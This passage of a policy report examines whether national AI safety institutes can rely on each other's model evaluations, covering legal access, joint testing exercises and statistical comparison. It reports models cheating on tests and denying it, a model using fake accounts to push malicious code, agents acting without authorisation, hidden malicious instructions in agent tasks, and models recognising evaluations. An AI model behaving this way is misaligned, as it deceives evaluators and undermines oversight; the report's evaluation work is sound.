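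During those 17 days, Britain had an unusually good reason to rely on American tests, because it could not count on running its own. But it would have had trouble judging them. In August, the American government had finalised a voluntary testing framework that covers hacking, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. By September 10 it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the American government had assured Britain that a model was safe enough to release, British officials would not have known what the testers had tried or what standard they had used to decide.

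### Britain and Canada

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their institutes' partnership, which dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) is the only one of these announcements to use the word "recognition". The two governments want to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

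This refers to security practices, not test results. For example, a standard might describe how a developer should protect a model's weights from theft. If Britain and Canada both recognised that standard, a company that had shown it met the standard in Britain might not have to prove it again in Canada. The Canadian institute could still ignore a British finding about what the model can do.

The two governments promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" on testing, so their partnership is mainly an exchange of information, with joint testing as a possibility.

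Institutes in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have a better way to exchange sensitive reports than most, because they can use the intelligence partnership's channels. This could matter a great deal for recognition, since the details an institute cannot publish are often the ones another institute needs. If British testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the public report might give the conclusion but leave out the questions and answers behind it. Canadian experts who saw those answers could judge for themselves whether the conclusion was justified.

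However, only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. If the best evidence is shared only through these channels, Network members such as France, Japan and Kenya will have to take more on trust than Canada does.

### The Network

The Network is also mainly a place to exchange information, although its members have run joint tests and agreed on some guidance for evaluators. It appears to have no equivalent of CISAC's yearly check or sanctions. A member that tests carelessly may lose the others' respect, but no published rule provides for fining or expelling it.

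The members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American government's aims as promoting innovation and encouraging practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments normally pursue their own interests in international bodies, but this can make their findings harder for others to accept. If the American institute reported that a cheap Chinese model was insecure, a Kenyan ministry considering the model might wonder whether commercial rivalry had influenced the choice of tests, even if the report was entirely correct.

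A second institute can help with this problem. The Kimi K3 assessment is more credible because Britain took part as well as the United States, though the two are close allies. The Kenyan ministry would probably find it even more convincing if Kenyan experts had helped with the testing.

Institutes accept each other's tools more readily than each other's results. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. An institute can check the code before using it and still run the test itself, so it gives up very little control.

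### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Governments made two broader statements on AI testing in the autumn of 2026. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led the first, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). When it appeared on September 21, it was signed by 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

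The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outsiders to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

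The phrase "trusted evaluation" comes close to the idea of recognition, but the signatories did not say whose evaluations a country should trust, or how it would decide. A country such as Moldova, which signed the Call but has no institute of its own in the Network, will probably have to rely on somebody else for most of the work if it is to have an evaluation of each new model.

The Paris Declaration came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, and the Élysée published the French government's version as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress-test results. They expect the Network to help make methods and results more comparable, and easier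 for countries in different regions to obtain.

A repository could do for evaluations some of what CIS-Net does for songs. PRS can look up a French song there because CISAC's rules require SACEM to enter it. The Paris signatories have not said who will run their repository, what the standard format will be or when anyone has to start using it. They can also decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish, and these may well include the most important findings about weapons or hacking.

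The developers who signed promised only to support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets one institute test its models could argue that it is doing enough. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

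The lack of shared limits is less of a problem for recognition than for safety in general. Canada could accept a British finding that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and then treat it more or less strictly than Britain does. But the Paris signatories did not agree to accept each other's findings either. They agreed to exchange information, which would be useful if they do it.

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 10, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only the Canadian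 list includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nor did the United States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Network's members split as follows:

| Network member | On the first list for the Call for Control | On the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
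| European Union | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Both statements stayed open to new signatures, so a "no" may only mean that a government was slow to sign. The absence of the United States matters most, because its institute is one of the few that regularly test leading models before release, and it has not promised to publish its findings in the Paris format.

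### How an institute obtains a model

An institute needs access to a model before it can share any evaluation results. Access is easy if the developer has published the model's weights. For an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the institute needs either the company's consent or a law that requires the company to cooperate.

| Body | How it obtains a model | What happens if the developer refuses |
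|---|---|---|
| British institute | The developer agrees | The institute has no legal power to insist |
| American institute | The developer agrees, and the White House also asks companies for previews | The institute cannot insist, but the White House can put pressure on the company |
| EU AI Office | It can request access under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

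The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to change Britain's position. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action from a company that considers its model less dangerous than the institute does.

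A new law would help only to a limited extent. As the committee notes, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay the model's release there. It would be particularly awkward for a company if British law required it to hand over a model and the American government asked it not to.

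Dependence on a company's consent can also affect what an institute is willing to publish. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) warns that an institute may lose future access if it criticises a developer too strongly. He adds that a company can mention government testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and Wählisch wants its government to settle in advance which authority can act on a serious finding.

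If Canada relied on a British evaluation, it would therefore be relying on Britain's willingness to displease the developer. There is some evidence that the British institute can be candid. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, and that nobody had been actively monitoring them. But admitting an embarrassing mistake of its own is not quite the same as criticising a company whose next model it hopes to test.

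The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements, but the government behind it has more influence over the companies. A presidential order asks developers to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By July 2026 the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Earlier that year it had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. A developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from a government with this much control over who can use its models.

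This influence limits what the institutes can promise each other. The American institute could offer to help its British counterpart obtain every new American model, but the White House could overrule it, as the events of September showed. An agreement to share evaluations would probably also need the developers' consent, because a company that gives a model to the British institute in confidence may not want a full report to reach nine other governments.

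The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three, but it can evaluate general-purpose models in only two situations. These are models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the office can evaluate one when the developer has not provided enough information to tell whether it is complying with the Act, or when the office is investigating a serious risk at European level. The Commission can request access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

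The Act mainly applies to models that developers place on the European market. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to certain American organisations at first, so the AI Office would probably have had little basis for demanding it.

### Could a foreign report count in the European Union?

Most institutes only advise their governments, so the Canadian institute, for example, needs no new law to accept a British finding. The law matters more when an evaluation has legal consequences for a developer, as it can in the EU.

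Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, provided they have the right expertise and are independent of AI developers. Someone from a foreign institute might qualify, although the Commission could be reluctant to give a sensitive investigation to another government's employee.

A foreign institute's completed report has no formal status under the article. The AI Office could still use it as a reason to question the developer or start its own evaluation. Basing a fine on it would be riskier, because the developer could challenge the fine in court and the Commission would then have to defend tests it had not run, perhaps without the confidential details. The Commission lost much of its case against the collecting societies for lack of proof, so it would presumably want stronger evidence than a foreign institute's report.

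A foreign institute has a better chance of having its evaluations accepted under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and did not find one.

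To qualify, evaluators need to know the subject, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The code does not require them to be European. If the British institute tested a new OpenAI model's hacking ability, OpenAI could therefore plausibly present the result as its outside evaluation for that risk. OpenAI would still need someone to examine the other risks, and a later version of the model might need a new test.

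This would be the closest thing to recognition under existing European law, but it would depend heavily on the developer, because OpenAI would choose the evaluator and decide when to provide the model. The AI Office could still conclude that the British test was too narrow or that the testers had too little time. It would also need to see the full report, since a developer could otherwise mention the test and leave out the worst results.

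Before a company can sell certain high-risk AI systems in the EU, such as the AI in some medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 39 of the Act, an organisation from outside the EU can do the same job if its country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation meets the requirements for notified bodies, or equivalent ones. The article was not written with AI safety institutes in mind.

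That goes beyond recognition and is closer to a mandate. A Canadian organisation with this authority could issue a certificate that is valid in France, much as SACEM can sell a licence that covers German songs. But it would be certifying a particular product, whereas the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 to find out what a general-purpose model could do. An institute would have to take on quite different work to use Article 39. Its country would also need an agreement with the EU that covers the AI Act, and no such agreement appears to exist yet.

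### Could it count in the United States?

A law signed in the US state of Illinois in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could probably use a British evaluation as evidence, for instance to check a company's own account of how dangerous its model is. But the evaluation could hardly replace the audit, because auditing a company involves more than testing one of its models.

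At the federal level, companies have instead made voluntary commitments. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord relies on independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Euronews headline *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) suggests there will be little enforcement.

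The White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are unlikely to hire a foreign institute. Such an institute works for its own government, and when the companies signed the accord, the White House was still asking two of them to keep new models from the British institute.

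An auditor could still read a British report and ask the company about it. This would be easiest if the report were public, or if the company had received a copy and agreed to share it. But the auditor would not be required to do either, and a company that disliked the findings would have little reason to mention them.

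## Are two institutes' evaluations comparable enough to rely on?

An official who reads a foreign evaluation needs to know whether a test at home would have given much the same result. The Network's members have looked into this three times by testing the same models together and comparing notes:

| Date | Models | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks |
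| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Up to 699 prompts per language; over 130,000 cybersecurity attempts |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models in each part | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; cybersecurity | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks with ten attempts each |

These models are weak by today's standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The reasons the institutes' results differed still matter, because the same things can go wrong when they test a new model.

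### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public. They chose easy benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) because they wanted to study the process of testing together. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two used the same examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's.

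The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. As Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final answer. A model cut off in the middle of a calculation, for example, gets no credit for a problem it could have solved. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with Britain's 94.8%.

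Without the other two scores, perhaps nobody would have noticed, because 89.9% does not look wrong. In the same way, SACEM would see nothing odd about a payment for 40 plays of a song that had been played 50 times.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean at 77.5 and the American at 82.7. This time there was no error to correct. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones.

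The British institute gave its score a margin of 0.4 points either way and the American institute gave a margin of 0.3, but the two scores differed by 9.4 points. Such margins cover only the chance variation within one way of running the test, so they can be tiny even when another reasonable prompt would change the score a great deal.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards against helping with harmful requests work as well in other languages as in English. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass the safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and speakers of each language at the participating institutes judged the responses.

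*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability rates of 85.1% for one model's responses and 73.7% for the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. These results came from a single run in each language, although trial runs in English and Japanese had been fairly consistent.

A third AI model graded the same responses. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu ones and 6.7% of the Korean ones. Often the automatic grader accepted a response because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The automatic grader accepted this answer, but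 the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

This matters for recognition because automatic grading is much cheaper than human grading. If the British institute relied on an automatic grader for a test in Japanese, the Japanese institute would have good reason to check some responses before accepting the result.

Careful human graders can also differ because they apply different laws and customs. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did. A response that counts as a failure in one country may be harmless in another, so a foreign institute may find the responses more useful than the grades.

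The British institute led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large, using the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark and a set of 13,000 prompts from France. The participants agreed on their prompts in advance and used Inspect, the British testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the first exercise.

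### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States did not, though the others used an American version of Cybench.

For the part on data leaks and fraud, the institutes gave agents simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The two automatic graders disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, more often than the grader in the earlier exercise.

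With only 156 tasks per language, a few judgements can noticeably change a score. The Canadian and French contributors report different English pass rates for the same model, 57.1% and 60%, a difference of four or five tasks.

A model can also get a good safety score because it is less capable. In the tasks about data leaks, one model scored about eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the model was worse in Farsi at using the tools it needed to do harm, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute that accepted the score without this explanation could wrongly assume that the next model would be as safe in Farsi.

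The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) and the full report. They used Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode, and changed one setting at a time. Under the standard prompt, one model solved about 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks. Changing any one setting made much less difference than the choice of benchmark.

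Removing one of the agents' tools had less effect than the testers expected, because the agents found workarounds. Without the tool for operating system commands, for example, they could issue the same commands through Python. The workarounds used far more computing, so a test with a tight limit on computing might have given a different result.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. But the report's list of key findings and UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, both give Model F as the more sensitive one. The detailed results are probably right, since they include the data, so a foreign institute that read only the summary would probably have adjusted the wrong model.

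Some tasks were faulty. One prompt gave the wrong name for a file ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents needed a file from the internet that their test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, though a better agent might have got around many of them.

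If ten institutes used the same benchmark, they would all repeat these mistakes, and their matching scores would look reassuring. A common test makes it easier to spot differences between institutes, but it doesn't reveal errors they share.

Members have continued to test together in smaller groups. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents could do common office and customer service tasks without leaking sensitive data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

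### What the institutes have agreed

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and identified eight areas of consensus on evaluation. Five concern how to run a test:

- Decide on its purpose beforehand.
- Match the elicitation to that purpose, whether it is to find the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
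- Make the results valid, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The other three are the rules for reports described earlier: repeatable methods, a separate account of each evaluation, and findings that non-specialists can follow.

The three joint tests support most of this advice, but it is so general that all three institutes in the SQuAD2.0 test could have followed it and still reported 73, 78 and 83. CAISI (2026) called the consensus "preliminary".

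The members also left five questions open. Should evaluators start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm? What should they prioritise, and what information should they share? How flexible should a template for reports be? How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and other software, rather than just the model? Canada's institute has since published its views on sharing, France's on priorities, and Singapore's on testing systems. The question about templates will matter to the governments that promised in Paris to publish findings in a standard format.

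In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed more detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, which separates how testers obtain a model's answers from how they score them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

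This freedom lets testers keep changing the prompt until the score goes up, which may leave them with one that just happens to suit those questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: a few questions for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for improving the elicitation, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the last part until they have finished adjusting.

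They should also keep full logs and record the model version, the company running it, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. With these records, the British institute could find a mistake like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score without repeating the whole test.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers only automated tests of language models, and mainly tests of what they can do using existing benchmarks. It leaves out much of what a government would want to know about a powerful new model:

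| Outside the guidance | What a government might want to know |
|---|---|
| Agent tests | Can the model break into a company's network without help? |
| Safeguard testing | Can a criminal trick it into giving forbidden advice? |
| Tests of behavioural tendencies | Does it deceive its users? |
| Human uplift studies | Can a novice do more damage with the model than with an internet search? |
| Expert assessment of capabilities | Can it do specialised work at a professional level? |
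| Interpretation of results | Is a score of 40% dangerous? |

For biological risks, the guidance covers a set of questions about viruses, but not a study of whether the model helps a novice in a laboratory. For cyberattacks, it covers security questions and short coding exercises, but not a long attack by an agent. It covers very little of the evidence on whether a model might deceive people or resist their control.

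The rest is therefore probably the smaller, and often less important, part of a frontier risk assessment. However, much of the advice on logs, settings and uncertainty also applies to agents, and the document refers readers to more specialised guides. AISI says the Network plans to focus on agents next.

The missing guidance on interpretation matters less for recognition than the other gaps, since each country can set its own limits on risk.

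### When one institute finds 40% and another 50%

In an invented example, the British and Japanese institutes test the same model's hacking skills. Each independently draws 200 tasks at random from the same large pool. The model solves 80 tasks in Britain (40%) and 100 in Japan (50%). Is this a real difference or just luck?

The standard error of the difference measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

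√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.0495, or about 4.95 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, which gives 10 ± 9.7 points, or about 0.3 to 19.7. If the institutes repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but only just, and the real gap could be anywhere from trivial to almost 20 points. The interval for the difference excludes zero, but the two institutes' separate intervals overlap, running from about 33% to 47% for Britain and from 43% to 57% for Japan. An official who compared the separate intervals might wrongly conclude that the institutes agree.

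Now suppose that both institutes use the same 200 tasks, with these results:

| | Solved in Japan | Not solved in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in Britain** | 70 | 10 |
| **Not solved in Britain** | 30 | 90 |

The scores are still 40% and 50%, but the interval for the difference shrinks to about 4 to 16 points. The institutes agree on 160 tasks, mostly because each task is about as hard in one country as in the other. Only the other 40 tasks contribute to the difference, and the testers can read the transcripts for those tasks to find out what happened.

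Using the same tasks also ensures that neither institute has an easier set. This was not a risk when both drew tasks at random from one pool, but institutes that build their own tests have no common pool. Two respectable cybersecurity benchmarks can give very different scores for the same model, as the Cybench and Intercode results show, and formulas for chance variation cannot correct for that difference.

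Suppose instead that the Japanese institute gave the model two attempts at each task and counted a success if either worked. A model with a 40% chance of success on every attempt would then solve 64% of the tasks. The gain would normally be smaller, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries, but it can still be large. In the 2025 agent tests, about half of the Intercode tasks had both successes and failures over ten attempts.

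If the two institutes used different elicitation, both scores could be correct, because they would measure performance under different conditions. If each institute ran 20,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 11 points, but an official would still have to decide whether one attempt or two was closer to what a real attacker would do.

Careful elicitation also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. If each institute kept a quarter of its 200 tasks for scoring, in line with the Network's advice, it would have 50. With the same percentages and separate sets of tasks, the interval would run from about −9 to 29 points, too wide to be of much use to the official. The institutes would need to use a much larger benchmark or run the same tasks as each other.

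Even so, a foreign institute can accept evidence that a model can do something more readily than evidence that it can't. If Japanese transcripts show that a model broke into a well-protected system, a lower score in Britain does not refute this, because the British testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

However, the success has to be genuine. Models sometimes pass a test by finding the answer online or reading a solution file that the testers left in the environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the British institute examined for this behaviour cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. If 20 of Japan's 100 successes had come from cheating, the difference between the two institutes' results would disappear.

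### Is it still the same model?

A British evaluation is of limited use to Canada if Canadians use a different version of the model. The developer may have retrained it or changed its safeguards since the test. Institutes can also receive different versions to test. If American companies again withheld new models from the British institute, it might test an older model than its American counterpart.

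Even a model with public weights can perform differently depending on who runs it. A provider may use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, or limit how much text it can take in. Software errors can also make the model perform worse. *Best Practice* recommends checking a few results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This can catch a badly installed model, but it is not an independent check on the developer.

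A statistical method may offer a cheaper way to detect a change. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method that accounts for how much each question reveals about a model. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the cost by 97–99%. The method could also detect when a different model was answering through the same online interface.

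The Canadian institute could use a short test of this kind to check whether the model available in Canada behaves like the one Britain tested. Passing would not prove the two were identical. These benchmarks measure things like truthfulness and how strictly a model refuses requests, so they could miss an improvement in hacking skills.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is also a poor guide to ordinary use if a model can detect the test and behaves differently as a result. In the 2025 agent tests, one model created a fake identity and applied for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use of such simulations.

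Newer models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench (2026)*, models read transcripts and estimated how likely each was to come from an evaluation. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Leading closed models also scored well above chance.

A model that recognises a test in somebody else's transcript may not change its own behaviour when tested, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

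Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential (2026)* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's evaluations. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and measuring this is an unsolved problem, according to the Network's guidance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested that the evaluator decided its results were too unreliable to use.

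In a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed on whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the institute and the company that built the models cannot agree on the reason, a Canadian official is unlikely to determine it by reading the report.

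Repeating the test in other countries would not necessarily help. A model that recognises a benchmark can do so wherever it is run, so ten institutes could all report the same misleadingly good behaviour. Private tests that look more like ordinary use would be a better check. However, institutes cannot compare results task by task unless they share the tasks, and sharing increases the risk that the tasks will leak into the training data of later models.

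*The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that would limit what testers claim when a model may have recognised the test. For example, the British institute might report that a model refused 95% of harmful requests under test conditions and commented on being tested in 9% of transcripts, without claiming that it would refuse as often in ordinary use. Canada could accept that finding but would still need other evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

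## How do countries recognise each other's tests in other fields?

SACEM lets PRS license French songs in Britain but has little assurance that PRS counts them correctly, apart from CISAC's occasional compliance reviews. An AI safety institute that relied on a foreign evaluation would need more assurance than this.

Governments already rely on foreign tests, inspections and measurements in other fields. Four systems for doing this, covering chemicals, IT security, medicines and measurement, began between 1981 and 2000 and still operate. The one for medicines took two decades to work properly, and the one for IT security now covers less than it did in 2000.

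### Chemical safety data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany, Japan and the United States has to give all three governments evidence about the chemical's effects on health and the environment. If each government insisted on its own tests, laboratories would have to run the same feeding study on rats three times.

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed in 1981 to prevent this. Under their Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a government must accept a foreign safety test if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

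Each Test Guideline sets out how to run a particular test, such as how many animals to use and how long to expose them. The guidelines leave testers much less choice than the Network's guidance on AI evaluations does.

Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory organises its work. For example, someone must be in charge of each study, and staff must keep their raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what they did. American regulators introduced such rules in the late 1970s, after discovering that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had been falsifying results. A laboratory must also follow the Test Guidelines, because a badly designed test isn't useful even if its records are perfect.

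A Japanese official who receives a German rat study cannot easily inspect the laboratory that ran it. German inspectors do that, and in 1989 the OECD adopted a framework for governments to recognise each other's inspections. Experts from other countries also evaluate each national inspection programme. Japan therefore doesn't need to assess every German laboratory, as long as it trusts the German inspectors.

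Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer starts with provisional status and gains full status only after its inspection programme passes an OECD evaluation. By 2021 Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand had full status, although Argentina's applied only to certain products, including industrial chemicals and pesticides.

A government may not reject a study simply because it comes from abroad, though it may reject one that did not follow the rules. It still draws its own conclusions from the data. The 1981 decision, which the OECD quotes in its laboratory principles, requires members to accept the data "for purposes of assessment". Japan could therefore ban a pesticide that Germany permits, even if both countries relied on the same rat study.

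The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies €309 million a year. It based this estimate on surveys of governments and the pesticide, biocide and industrial chemical industries in April 2018. Much of the evidence therefore came from companies that benefit from the system, and nobody can observe what they would have spent without it. The estimate could also be too low, because the surveys left out makers of medicines, which the system also covers. Laboratories also use fewer animals under the system, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*.

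### IT security certificates

A government office cannot easily tell how well a firewall it buys will resist attack. The manufacturer can pay a licensed laboratory to evaluate the firewall under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other members accept that certificate, so the manufacturer does not need a new evaluation in each member country.

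Some members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) counted 18 issuing members in March 2023 and 36 members in total in August 2025, when Cyprus joined. Bangladesh, Belgium, Jordan and Ukraine had also recently joined as accepting members. A country without its own laboratories can therefore take part openly as a user of other countries' certificates.

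Members can also change roles. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because few British developers wanted them and its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, followed in October 2021. Both countries still accept foreign certificates. If too many members did the same, the remaining issuers would have to do all the work, though manufacturers pay for the evaluations, which reduces the burden.

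Issuing members have to prove their competence to each other. Before a country can issue certificates that others will recognise, experts from existing members observe its certification body handling a real case. They then reassess it periodically. This check is more demanding than CISAC's yearly request for documents because the experts can ask why an evaluator accepted a particular piece of evidence.

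The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At level 2, evaluators rely mainly on tests and descriptions of the design, while at level 4 they also look at some of the source code.

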